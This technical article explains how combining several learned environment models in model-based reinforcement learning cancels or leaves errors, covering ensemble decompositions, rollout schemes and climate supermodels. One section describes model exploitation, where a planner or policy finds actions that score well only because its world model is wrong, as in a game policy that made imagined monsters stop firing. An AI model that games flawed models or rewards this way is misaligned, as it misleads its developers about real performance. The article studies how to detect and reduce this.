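# Combining several learned models of an environment to correct their individual errors

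## What is a learned environment model, and how does a single one fail?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards how to act. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its environment, a function that predicts what will happen next if it takes a given action, and uses these predictions to decide what to do. No such model is exact, and its errors can do more harm than errors in most other kinds of forecasting, because an agent that searches for the best predicted outcome tends to find outcomes that the model overestimates. One proposed remedy is to combine several learned models of the same environment in the hope that each corrects the others' mistakes, but whether this works depends on what kind of mistakes they make.

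### A running robot and its model

A common test case is Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which the *state* consists of the joint angles, the joint velocities and the position of the centre of mass of part of the body. The *action* is a set of numbers that drives the joints. The *reward* for each step is the forward speed minus a small penalty for effort (0.05 times the squared size of the action). An episode lasts 100 steps, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

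An *environment model*, also called a "dynamics model" or "world model", takes the current state and action and predicts the next state, and often the reward as well. Kurutach and colleagues use a neural network as their model. They record transitions from the robot (state, action, next state) and adjust the network until the average squared difference between predicted and recorded next states is small. The network predicts only the change in state, so it doesn't have to reproduce its input. When the observations are images, designers often use a *latent model*, which compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code.

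The agent can use the model to plan or to train its policy on imagined data. To plan, it tries many candidate action sequences in the model from its present state, picks the one with the highest predicted return, carries out the first action for real, and then plans again from the resulting state. When training on imagined data, the policy practises in the model instead of the real environment. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, traces this second use to Dyna, a 1990 scheme in which every real step improves the model and the model then supplies many extra practice steps. Both uses reduce the need for real trials, which matters because a real robot cannot safely fall over millions of times. But, as Bista also points out, one wrongly learned transition can mistrain the policy many times over.

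Both uses depend on *rollouts*, chains of predictions in which the model's output at one step becomes its input at the next.

### Three sources of error

When the robot's front foot lands somewhere other than where the model predicted, the error can have three distinct causes.

One source of error is randomness in the environment. If the floor has slippery patches that come and go unpredictably, even a perfect model can only give the odds of a slip. This is usually called *aleatoric uncertainty*, and more data does not remove it. But some apparent randomness comes from missing information. Kurutach and colleagues did not include in the state whether the feet touch the ground, so two situations that the model cannot tell apart can lead to different outcomes.

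Another cause of error is chance in training. A neural network starts from random weights and learns from whatever experience the robot happened to collect. Retraining it from new random weights on a new sample changes its predictions, typically most where data is sparse. The part of the error that changes from run to run is called *variance*.

*Systematic error*, or *bias*, is the error that remains after any number of such repetitions. It can come from the model's design, if the function is too rigid to follow the real motion, or from how the data was collected. If the robot only ever collected data while trotting, recording more trotting still provides no examples of galloping. Every model of that design will then predict galloping in much the same way, guided by its *inductive bias*, the assumptions in its design and training that determine how it generalises beyond its data.

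*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) illustrates the trade-off between rigidity and flexibility by fitting polynomials to noise-free samples of a smooth curve. A polynomial of degree six was too rigid to match even all the points it was fitted to. One of degree nine could pass through the sampled points, but it strayed further from the curve elsewhere. The curves represented the values of actions rather than the motion of a robot, but the fitting problem is the same. More flexibility reduced the error caused by the polynomial's limited form but made the result depend more on which points were sampled.

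Here, "bias" always means systematic error. Reinforcement-learning papers have used "model bias" since at least the early 2010s, often to mean any model error that misleads the policy. Kurutach and colleagues use it for a policy's tendency to exploit regions with too little data, whatever kind of error the model makes there. A method that "reduces model bias" in the broad sense may therefore have reduced only variance and left the systematic error unchanged.

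*Epistemic uncertainty*, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, comes from limited knowledge, so more data could reduce it. It includes variance, as well as systematic error caused by a gap in the data, provided that the new data covers the gap. Error from an overly rigid model fits neither category well, because it can persist however much data the model gets.

### Compounding error

A model can be accurate over one step and useless over fifty. After the first step of a rollout, the model bases each prediction on its previous one, so small errors grow as the rollout continues, a problem called *compounding error*.

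How fast the error grows depends on the system. Suppose that the model is wrong by at most ε in any one step, and that one step of the real dynamics stretches a small gap between two states by a factor of at most L. The error after a step is then at most L times the error before it, plus ε. After H steps this adds up to

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε × (L^H − 1) / (L − 1).

If ε = 0.01, the bound for L = 1.1 is 0.16 after ten steps and 11.6 after fifty. For L = 0.9, it stays below 0.1 however long the rollout. The bound also assumes that the one-step error stays below ε at every state the rollout visits. This is optimistic, because a rollout that drifts off course soon reaches states unlike any in the training data.

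Experiments in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) support the dependence on L. They used networks trained on a simple three-variable system with adjustable stability. When the system was stable, so that disturbances died away, the prediction error soon reached a plateau. As the system came close to instability, the predictions quickly got worse, and beyond that point the errors grew too fast to plot. More random noise in the system made predictions less accurate but did not make them diverge faster. The common picture of error that multiplies at every step is therefore too simple. But Lambert and colleagues report that in most of their simulated cases, the error levelled off only when the predictions were already useless for choosing actions.

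### Model exploitation

*Model exploitation* occurs when a planner or a policy arrives at actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them. It requires an optimiser, whereas compounding error would happen even if nobody used the predictions.

The best-known case comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained a latent model on recordings of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs and scores one point per time step survived, up to 2,100. They then trained a policy entirely inside the model. With the randomness of the model's predictions at the lowest setting they report, the policy survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, compared with 210 for a policy that acted at random. The imagined score alone gave no sign of this failure. In early trials, they had noticed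 a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from ever firing in some rollouts, which did not work in the real game. The model was still useful, since the same procedure with more randomness in the predictions produced a policy that averaged 1,092 steps in the real game, though with a wide spread.

A planner can exploit a model's errors even when the model has no unusual flaw. Suppose the robot can choose among ten actions whose true value is exactly zero, and the model's predicted value for each is off by a random amount, anywhere between −1 and +1 with equal probability. Each prediction is right on average, but the planner picks the action with the highest one. The largest of m such errors averages (m − 1)/(m + 1), as van Hasselt and colleagues prove. For ten actions this is 9/11, so the chosen action has an average predicted value of about 0.82 and a true value of zero. The average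 overestimate is 0.33 with two actions and 0.98 with a hundred, so searching over more actions makes the problem worse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, treat the same effect as a general problem of ranking options by uncertain estimates.

When all ten actions are equally good, the planner gets less reward than the model predicted, but no other choice would have been better. The planner can lose reward when the model's errors are larger for some actions than for others. In a modified example, one action is familiar and has a true value of 0.5, which the model predicts exactly. The other nine are still worth zero, with prediction errors between −1 and +1. Each of the nine has a one-in-four chance of a prediction above 0.5, so the chance that the planner picks one of them over the good action is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%.

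Kurutach and colleagues give this as the reason the usual guards against overfitting are not enough. Those guards test a model on data like its training data, but optimisation steers the policy towards regions where data is scarce and the model is poor. In their experiments with a single model of a simulated swimmer, the predicted return went up by the end of each round of policy training while the real return went down. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) likens such plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has tuned until a neural network gets them wrong. Here the planner does the tuning, even if nobody intends it.

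*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally examines how far a better model can avoid this problem in environments with finitely many states and actions. It calls a model exploitable if some policy ranks strictly above another in the model but strictly below it in the real environment. Its main theorem states that, over any reasonably rich set of policies, a model is always exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the environment does, or either the model or the environment ranks them all equally. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not help. The theorem alone is little cause for alarm, because it counts reversals of any size, however trivial.

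The paper's second result, about the size of the reversals, is more useful. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action, and let N be the effective planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps that carry weight. With rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound can be rearranged to show that model and environment never disagree about two policies by more than

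N(N − 1)δ / (1 + (N − 1)δ)

on both sides at once. For δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 10, this comes to 0.83 out of a possible return of 10. For a horizon of 100 it is about 50 out of 100. These are worst cases, and a typical model may do much better. Still, a model that misplaces only 1% of the probability can in principle reverse very large differences once the plan is long enough.

In practice, the damage from model errors varies. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which describes a planner that works inside a latent model, compares predicted with actual returns on one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and finds only small differences. The paper attributes this to a short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step, which lets the agent correct course before errors build up. It also acknowledges that its models for other environments may be less accurate.

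### Two reasons to use more than one model

An *ensemble* is a set of models of the same design that differ in their random starting points or data samples. A *multi-model combination* consists of models of different design or origin that predict the same environment, such as a neural network and a physics simulator that uses the robot's measured weights and lengths. The models in either are called its *members*.

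The first reason to combine models is that their errors may cancel. In the example of the ten worthless actions, a second model could judge the action that the first one picked. If its errors are independent of the first model's, its prediction for that action averages zero, which is correct, and the overestimate of 0.82 disappears. Van Hasselt and colleagues built their learning method on this idea, using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. Averaging the models' predictions is another way to try to cancel errors. But if both models overrate the same action for the same reason, the second model won't correct the first one's mistake.

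The other hope is that *disagreement*, the spread of the members' predictions, reveals where the errors are. Members with plenty of data about the slippery floor should all predict the same odds of a slip, so their average predictions should agree even though the outcome is uncertain. Where data is scarce, their predictions should differ. Disagreement would then track epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty, and an agent could avoid the actions on which its models differ. Bista treats agreement among members as grounds for confidence. That is safe only if the members would not all make the same mistake, which they might in an ordinary ensemble. The members that Kurutach and colleagues train share one design and one set of recordings, and differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. If the recordings contain no galloping, all the members must predict the gallop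 from the same evidence with the same inductive bias, and they may well agree on a wrong answer.

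## Which errors does averaging cancel, and which does it leave?

The simplest way to combine several environment models is to average their predictions for the same state and action. How much this helps depends on how the models' errors relate to one another. This dependence is exact for squared error, but it applies to one prediction at a time, and averaging inside a rollout raises additional problems.

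### The error of the mean

Suppose three members predict the running robot's forward speed after the next step as 1.3, 1.2 and 0.8, and the true speed is 1.0. The mean prediction is 1.1, which has a squared error of 0.01. The members' squared errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.04, which average 0.0567.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the difference between these two figures. Write y for the true value, qᵢ for the prediction of member i and q̄ for the mean prediction. Each member's error is its distance from the mean plus the error of the mean:

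qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squares and a cross term, 2(qᵢ − q̄)(q̄ − y). The cross term averages to zero over the members, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives the *ambiguity decomposition*:

(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)².

The squared error of the mean equals the members' average squared error minus their spread around the mean, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. In the example, the spread is (0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3²)/3 = 0.0467, so the squared error of the mean is 0.0567 − 0.0467 = 0.01. The identity also holds for a weighted mean, as long as the weights are positive, add up to one and are the same in all the averages. For a state with many numbers, it holds for each number, and therefore also when the squared errors and spreads are summed over all of them.

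Since the spread cannot be negative, the mean never has a larger squared error than the average member, but it can easily have a larger one than the best member. If one model is exactly right and another is off by 0.6, their mean is off by 0.3. With two members, the mean beats the better one only if the worse one errs in the opposite direction and by less than three times as much. An agent that knew which model was right would use that model alone, but it usually doesn't know, so the guarantee of doing no worse than the average member is still useful.

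If every prediction rises by 0.5, the members predict 1.8, 1.7 and 1.3. Their spread is still 0.0467, but their mean is now 1.6, with a squared error of 0.36. The members' average squared error is 0.4067, so averaging removes only about a ninth of it. Averaging doesn't reduce the absolute error at all. The members are off by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, an average of 0.6, and the mean is also off by 0.6. The two are equal whenever all the members err on the same side. Squared error falls slightly only because squaring gives larger errors more weight.

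An agent can calculate the spread of the members' predictions for any action without trying the action, because the calculation doesn't use the true value. For the same reason, the spread can't reveal an error that all the members share. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the members' average squared error is always at least as large as their spread. A large spread therefore proves that this average error is large, but a small spread doesn't show whether the members are accurate.

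### How much a larger ensemble helps

The ambiguity decomposition describes one set of predictions already made. Estimating an ensemble's likely gain in advance requires considering how the predictions would vary if training were repeated.

Suppose that each member's prediction varies from one training run to the next with variance s², and that any two members' deviations have correlation r. If r is 0, the deviations are unrelated, and if r is 1 they are identical. The variance of the mean of M members is the sum of M variances (s² each) and M(M − 1) covariances (rs² each), divided by M². This simplifies to

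s² × (r + (1 − r)/M).

The table gives the share of a single model's variance that remains.

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| 20 | 5% | 52.5% | 90.5% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | 90% |

As M grows, the second term of the formula shrinks to zero and the first stays the same, so the correlation r limits how much averaging can reduce the error. At r = 0.5, even an unlimited ensemble is only as good as two independent models, and at r = 0.9 it is only as good as about 1.1 independent models.

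Members trained on the same recordings will usually have some correlation, because they differ in their random starting weights but share the chance effects of which recordings were collected. If these two sources of variance are independent, r is the recordings' share of the total variance. Adding members with new starting weights averages out the variance from the weights and leaves the variance from the recordings. One can also treat the recordings as fixed, as Mattei and Garreau (2023) do in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* when they count networks with different starting weights as independent. The correlation is then zero, and the chance effects of the recordings become part of the error that every member shares.

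Mattei and Garreau also prove that adding a member never increases the expected loss if the loss is convex and the members are *exchangeable*. A loss is convex if the loss of the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their losses, which is true of both squared and absolute error. Members are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so there is no prior reason to trust one more than another. For squared error, by the formula above, going from M − 1 to M members reduces the variance by (1 − r)s²/(M(M − 1)). At r = 0.5, the second member removes 25% of a single model's variance and the fifth only 2.5%.

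If the models are not exchangeable, adding one can make the average worse. For example, adding an exact copy of one of two independent models raises the variance of the mean from 0.5s² to 0.56s², because the copied model's errors now count twice. A collection of environment models that contains several near-copies of one design has the same problem. When one model is known to be much better than the others, Mattei and Garreau recommend a weighted average. Krogh and Vedelsby show how to choose such weights from estimates of each model's error and of the correlations between models. They note that the best weight for a model can be zero if it is inaccurate enough or similar enough to the rest.

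### When biases cancel

The formula so far covers only variance. To include systematic error, let a member's bias be the amount by which its average prediction over all training runs lies above or below the true average outcome. The expected squared error of the mean prediction is then

noise + (average bias)² + s² × (r + (1 − r)/M).

The noise is the aleatoric part of the error, which no combination of models can remove. Ueda and Nakano derived the general form of this equation in 1996, usually called the *bias-variance-covariance decomposition*. It has a separate variance for each member and a separate covariance for each pair.

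Suppose that every member overestimates the robot's speed by 0.3 on average and varies around that with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that s² = 0.04, and that r = 0.5. Leaving the noise aside, a single model has an expected squared error of 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. Averaging five members reduces this to 0.114, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it to 0.11, which is still about 85% of the single model's error. If half of a very large ensemble instead had a bias of −0.3, with the variances and correlations unchanged, the biases would cancel and the error would fall to 0.02.

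Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) call the difference between the two cases *disparity* in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. For squared error, disparity is the spread of the members' biases around their average. The ambiguity decomposition applies to biases as well as to individual predictions, so the squared bias of the combination equals the average of the members' squared biases minus the disparity. When all the members have the same design and learn from the same kind of data, their average predictions coincide, so the disparity is zero and the ensemble has exactly the bias of one member. Disparity can be positive when members have different inductive biases. By the same reasoning, it can also be positive when members share a design but learn from systematically different recordings, such as one of trotting and one of galloping.

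Averaging can cancel bias only if some models overestimate and others underestimate, because positive weights that add up to one always give a bias between the lowest and the highest. With biases of 0.3 and −0.1, equal weights leave a bias of 0.1, and weights of one quarter and three quarters leave none. With biases of 0.5 and 0.1, the mean has a bias of 0.3, which is worse than using the second model alone. Wood and colleagues write that sufficiently different model families always reduce the bias, but this is true only in comparison with the average member.

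The right weights may also differ from state to state. One model might overestimate the robot's speed on level ground and underestimate it on a slope, so weights that cancel the error on level ground could increase it on the slope. Only measurements can show whether models of different designs err in opposite directions.

An experiment by Wood and colleagues illustrates how much error can remain when members are alike. They predicted California house prices with decision trees, which base each prediction on the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. A single tree of limited depth had a mean squared error of 0.47. Averaging 30 such trees reduced it to 0.35, and averaging 30 trees of unlimited depth reduced it to 0.30. About 0.28 of that 0.30 was bias. Averaging had removed nearly all of the variance, so adding more trees of the same kind would barely reduce the error.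 The bias figure includes any noise in the recorded prices, because they estimated bias against those prices.

### Other ways to score a prediction

For many measures of error besides the squared one, Wood and colleagues prove a common formula. Apart from noise, it reads

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity.

For squared error, "average bias" is the average of the members' squared biases, and *diversity* is the expected spread of the members around the combined prediction. The earlier ensemble of five members with a bias of 0.3 has an average bias of 0.09, an average variance of 0.04 and a diversity of 0.016. Adding the first two and subtracting the third again gives 0.114. In the mixed ensemble, with biases of 0.3 and −0.3, the first two terms are the same but diversity rises to 0.11, of which 0.09 is disparity. Diversity includes both chance variation that averages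 out and differences between the members' biases.

The formula is exact for a family of losses called *Bregman divergences*, provided that the combination rule matches the loss. To construct a Bregman divergence, draw a strictly convex curve φ and its tangent at the prediction q. The loss is the height of the curve above that tangent at the true value y:

φ(y) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(y − q).

If φ(q) = q², this is the squared error (y − q)². The matching rule applies φ′ to each prediction, takes the ordinary mean, and applies the inverse of φ′ to the result. This gives the ordinary mean for squared error; the geometric mean for Poisson loss, which suits counts; and the harmonic mean for Itakura-Saito loss, which compares positive quantities by their ratio. For *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome, the rule gives the geometric mean of the members' probabilities,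 rescaled to add up to one.

If the averaging rule does not match the error measure, the gain from averaging can depend on the outcome as well as on how far the members disagree. Suppose two members put the chance that the robot slips at 0.7 and 0.97. Their rescaled geometric mean is about 0.90, and its cross-entropy is 0.085 below the members' average whether or not the robot slips, so this gain depends only on their disagreement. Their ordinary mean is 0.835, and its cross-entropy is below the members' average by 0.013 if the robot slips and by 0.553 if it doesn't. The ordinary mean also never does worse than the average member here, but its gain does not measure disagreement alone.

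Many environment models predict a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for the next state. Heskes (2025) shows in *Bias-variance decompositions* that the matching rule for the usual loss, the negative log-likelihood, is again a geometric average of the distributions. This rule can be a poor choice because it ignores differences between the members' means when it sets the variance. If two members predict speeds of 0.8 and 1.2, each with a variance of 0.01, the geometric average has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.01, the same as if both had predicted 1.0. An equal mixture of the two distributions also has a mean of 1.0, but its variance is 0.05 because it includes the spread between the members' means. Wood and colleagues stress that they chose their rules to make the formula exact, and they do not claim that these rules predict better than others.

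Wood and colleagues left open which losses have the underlying split into bias and variance. Heskes proves that, among continuous losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction, only Bregman divergences have it, up to an invertible change of variables. Absolute error therefore lacks this split, but the absolute error of the mean prediction still cannot exceed the members' average absolute error.

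### Right-or-wrong predictions

Some predictions are either right or wrong, such as whether the robot will fall. The *0/1 loss* for these predictions is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the usual way to combine the members' predictions is a majority vote.

Wood and colleagues prove that no measure of disagreement alone can account for the gain from combining members under 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Suppose that 60% of the members predict that a robot will fall and 40% predict that it won't, so the majority predicts a fall. If the robot falls, the average member's loss is 0.4 and the majority's is 0, a gain of 0.4. If it stays up, the average member's loss is 0.6 and the majority's is 1, so voting increases the loss by 0.4. The members disagree to the same extent in both cases. Wood and colleagues prove the same result for any other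 combination rule.

When an ensemble is scored by accuracy, adding members makes a good one better and a bad one worse. If members are independent and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 65% of the time and a vote of five 68%. If each is right 40% of the time, those votes are right 35% and 32% of the time. Mattei and Garreau prove a more general version for large ensembles and test it on a network that classifies images of skin lesions as melanoma or benign. They created the members by randomly switching off parts of the network. As they added members, accuracy rose on images that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on those it would get wrong, so overall accuracy showed no clear trend. The cross-entropy loss fell on both groups of images.

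This matters for planning because an agent has to pick one action, which is either the best one or not. If most members overrate the same worthless action, adding more members' votes makes the agent more likely to choose it.

### Why more disagreement is not always better

In the formula of Wood and colleagues, diversity has a minus sign, so increasing it lowers the combined error as long as the members' individual errors do not increase. Krogh and Vedelsby stated this condition in 1994, in the sentence before "We want the networks to disagree!"

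The three predictions of the robot's speed show why the condition matters. If the highest rises from 1.3 to 3.3 and the lowest falls from 0.8 to −1.2, the mean is still 1.1 and its squared error is still 0.01. The spread grows from 0.0467 to 3.38, but the members' average squared error grows by the same amount, from 0.0567 to 3.39.

In practice, methods that make models disagree more also tend to make each model less accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 examples and withheld a different set of examples from each network. This made the networks more varied but left each with less to learn from. With 40 examples withheld per network, the ensemble's error was about the same as with none withheld. In other set-ups, they found that withholding examples could raise or lower the error. They also counted only ensembles in which at least four of the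 five networks had trained successfully. This made withholding nothing look better than it was, because training often failed in that case.

Wood and colleagues found a clearer case with networks that recognise handwritten digits. Ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units were considerably more diverse than ensembles of networks with 100. The ensembles of larger networks still did better, because their members' lower average bias and variance outweighed the loss of diversity.

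Diversity is a good guide to how well an ensemble performs when nothing else changes. In these digit experiments, it accounted for more than 99% of the variation in how much ensembles of different sizes improved on their average member, because adding members leaves their average bias and variance unchanged. But when Wood and colleagues kept ten members and varied the depth of the decision trees instead, the figure dropped to 59%. A designer who changes the members themselves therefore has to measure the combined prediction's error directly, since a rise in diversity may only mean that the members have become less accurate.

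## How should predictions be combined over many steps?

A planner needs rollouts of many steps. An agent with an ensemble of models can combine their predictions at every step, at the end of a rollout, or only when it adds up the rewards. The same models can give very different forecasts depending on this choice.

### Four ways to roll out an ensemble

Suppose the true state is a single number that stays at 1. One model multiplies it by 1.1 at every step and the other by 0.9, so after one step each is off by 0.1, in opposite directions.

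With *separate rollouts*, each model runs on its own for ten steps and the agent averages the two final states. With *step-wise averaging*, both models predict the next state from the same current state, and the agent uses the average of their predictions as the current state for the next step. The agent can also produce many rollouts and pick a random model at every step, so one rollout might use the factors 1.1, 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and so on. Alternatively, it can pick a random model at the start of each rollout and keep it to the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) uses these two sampling schemes in the planning method PETS, under the names TS1 (a new model at every step) and TS∞ (one model throughout).

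The table gives the forecast after ten steps and its spread, measured as the standard deviation of the final predictions.

| Scheme | Mean forecast | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rollouts, averaged at the end | 1.47 | 1.12 |
| Step-wise averaging | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Random member at every step | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| One member per rollout | 1.47 | 1.12 |

After ten steps, the separate rollouts end at 1.1¹⁰ = 2.59 and 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. The first is 1.59 too high and the second only 0.65 too low, so their mean is 47% too high, even though the errors cancel exactly after one step. After fifty steps the mean is 58.7. Step-wise averaging avoids this by averaging the factors before they compound, which gives (1.1 + 0.9)/2 = 1 at every step.

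Drawing a random member at every step also gives a mean of 1. Each draw multiplies the expected square of the state by (1.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 1.01, so the standard deviation after ten steps is √(1.01¹⁰ − 1), or about 0.32. The spread stays moderate because most rollouts use both models, so their errors partly cancel. About a quarter of the rollouts use each model exactly five times and end at 0.95.

The example favors step-wise averaging because the one-step errors cancel exactly in every state. Even here, averaging at each step hides how far the models disagree. Both models restart from the same state at every step, so at step ten they predict 1.1 and 0.9, each 0.1 from the mean, just as at step one. If each model continued from its own predictions instead, they would be 2.24 apart. An agent that treats disagreement as a warning would therefore get almost no warning. Chua and colleagues make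 a related objection to feeding back the mean, which is that small biases can compound quickly and nothing indicates how good the predicted state still is.

Keeping one member per rollout treats the models as competing hypotheses about an environment whose rules do not change from step to step. It also lets the agent estimate aleatoric uncertainty from the variance among rollouts of the same member, and epistemic uncertainty from the variance between the members' average rollouts. Neither model in the example contains any randomness, so the whole variance of 1.26 (the square of 1.12) is epistemic. If the agent draws a new member at every step, it can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because a change of model has the same effect on a rollout as randomness in the environment. In Chua and colleagues' planning experiments, however, the choice of scheme mattered much less than the type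 of model.

### When every model errs in the same direction

If the two factors are 1.1 and 1.05, all four schemes overshoot. Separate rollouts end at 2.59 and 1.63, with a mean of 2.11, and keeping one member per rollout gives the same mean. Step-wise averaging multiplies the state by 1.075 at each step and reaches 2.06. Random draws also average 2.06, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and no sequence of draws can end below 1.63. Under step-wise averaging, the visible spread is only 0.05, but the error is 1.06.

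Unequal weights can correct this. A weight w on the first model and 1 − w on the second gives the right factor if

1.1w + 1.05(1 − w) = 1,

which requires w = −1. The better model then has a weight of 2, and 2 × 1.05 − 1.1 = 1. The combination takes the difference between the two models and extrapolates beyond the better one. Non-negative weights that add up to one can't extrapolate, so the best they can do is to use the better model alone, which ends at 1.63.

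Two equal weights of 0.465 would also give a factor of 1, but they add up to only 0.93. If the state included a second number that both models correctly predicted to be constant, these weights would shrink it by 7% at every step. The weights have to add up to one to preserve values that both models predict correctly.

The weights 2 and −1 work over any number of steps, as long as the agent applies them at every step. If it instead runs separate rollouts and combines only their final predictions, the correct weights depend on the rollout length. They are 1.83 and −0.83 after five steps, and 1.65 and −0.65 after ten.

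Negative weights can amplify random error in the models' predictions. If each prediction has variance s² and the errors are independent, weights of 2 and −1 give a combined variance of (2² + 1²)s² = 5s², ten times as much as equal weights. If the errors have correlation r, the variance is (5 − 4r)s², so the method is safer when the models' random errors are nearly the same. The agent also needs data to determine on which side of the models' predictions the true value lies.

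### Averages that no model predicts

Averaging predictions at each step can fail badly when the models predict distinct outcomes. Suppose an object is moving towards an obstacle that extends 0.3 metres to either side of its path. One model predicts that the object drifts 0.1 metres to the left at every step, and the other predicts the same drift to the right. After ten steps, the models predict that the object passes the obstacle a metre to either side of its centre. The average of these two positions is at the centre, so the averaged forecast is a collision that neither model predicts.

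The guarantee for squared error still holds. If the object passes on the left, the members' squared errors are 0 and 4, which average 2, and the squared error of the mean is 1. But planning depends on whether there will be a collision, and either model would predict that better than the mean. The reverse mistake is more dangerous. If each model predicts that the object will hit a different gatepost, the mean prediction is that it will pass safely between them.

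Drawing a random member at every step does not solve the problem, because the object then wanders left and right. After ten steps, it is within 0.2 metres of the centre in 66% of rollouts, and there it hits the obstacle. If the agent uses the same member throughout each rollout, none of the rollouts hits the obstacle. The agent should then average the rollouts' rewards, not their positions, as PETS does when scoring a sequence of actions. Chua and colleagues also tested *moment matching*, which fits a single bell curve to all the predictions at every step and draws the next states from it. In this example, the curve would peak at the obstacle.

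A milder form of the problem affects anything that oscillates. If two models of the running robot predict the right stride but drift apart in timing, averaging their leg angles shortens the stride. For a smooth back-and-forth swing, the leg in the averaged prediction moves 71% as far as it should when the models are a quarter of a cycle apart, and not at all when they are half a cycle apart.

Averaging states may not make sense for latent models. Two latent models trained separately usually encode states differently, so the mean of their codes need not correspond to any state. Each model can still run its own rollouts, and the agent can average the predicted rewards.

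### Supermodels in climate science

Climate scientists usually average finished simulations, which is the same as using separate rollouts. The weather in different models drifts out of step, so averaging smooths out its variations, just as it shortens the robot's stride. In a *supermodel*, the models exchange states while they run. *Supermodeling* (Schevenhoven, Keenlyside and colleagues, 2023) lists three requirements: the models' errors must be able to offset one another, the links between models must keep them in nearly the same state, and past observations must determine the strength of those links.

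In *A multi-model ensemble method that combines imperfect models through learning*, Van den Berge, Selten and colleagues (2011) linked imperfect models of small chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly. One system was Lorenz 63, three equations often used as a stand-in for the atmosphere. They treated the standard version as the truth and made three faulty copies by changing every parameter by 30% to 40%. Two copies settled into a constant state, and the third remained chaotic but its variations were too large. They then joined the copies into a "supermodel" by adding terms that pulled each variable towards its values in the other two copies. They chose the strengths of these 18 pulls by minimising the supermodel's squared error over short runs from 200 points on the true trajectory. Later errors counted for less, because even a perfect model diverges from the truth if it starts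 from a slightly different state.

The trained supermodel came very close to the true system's long-run behaviour. In another system, Lorenz 84, two of the faulty copies repeated a fixed cycle and the third settled to a point, so no average of their finished runs could be chaotic. The supermodel, which linked the three copies, was chaotic, and its means and standard deviations almost matched those of the true system.

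Schevenhoven, Selten and colleagues (2019) used a much larger system, the simplified global climate model SPEEDO, in *Improving weather and climate predictions by training of supermodels*. Their *weighted supermodel* uses step-wise averaging with trained weights. All the members share one state, each member calculates how fast that state should change, and the supermodel follows the weighted sum of these rates. A standard version of SPEEDO again served as the truth, and the members differed from it in three atmospheric parameters.

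They compared two ways to train the weights. Schevenhoven and Selten's *An efficient training scheme for supermodels* had proposed using the first, *cross pollination in time*, to train weights. Every model takes one step from the true state. For each variable, the procedure keeps the prediction closest to the truth and continues from there. A model's weight is the share of steps in which its prediction was closest, so a model that was closest in 6 of 20 steps gets a weight of 0.3. The second method, the *synch rule*, nudges the supermodel towards the observations as it runs and continually adjusts the weights. If the supermodel is too warm, the weights fall for models that are pushing the temperature up and rise for models that are pushing it down. Cross pollination needed about a week of data and the synch rule about a year.

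The first test combined one model that was 1.37 °C too warm on global average with one that was 0.38 °C too cold. Over a 30-year average, the supermodel's errors were no larger than those of the true model restarted from a slightly different state. But the best weighted average of the two finished simulations did about as well for high-altitude winds, because the models' errors were nearly opposite. The supermodel's advantage was in short-term forecasts, where its temperature error reached 0.3 °C only around day 8, compared with around day 3 for the individual models. A weighted average of the two separate forecasts was better than either model but clearly worse than the supermodel.

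In the second test, all four members were too warm, by 0.45 to 1.37 °C, so no positively weighted average of their finished simulations could beat the best member. The supermodel still came close to the true climate with positive weights, because the members' parameters lay on both sides of the true values even though their climates did not. Suppose that a climate is too warm by the square of the error in some parameter. A parameter that is 1 too high and one that is 1 too low both give a climate that is 1 °C too warm, and the average of the two climates is also 1 °C too warm. But a model with the average parameter has no error. An error that looks shared at the end of a rollout can therefore come from one-step errors in opposite directions, which step-wise averaging can cancel.

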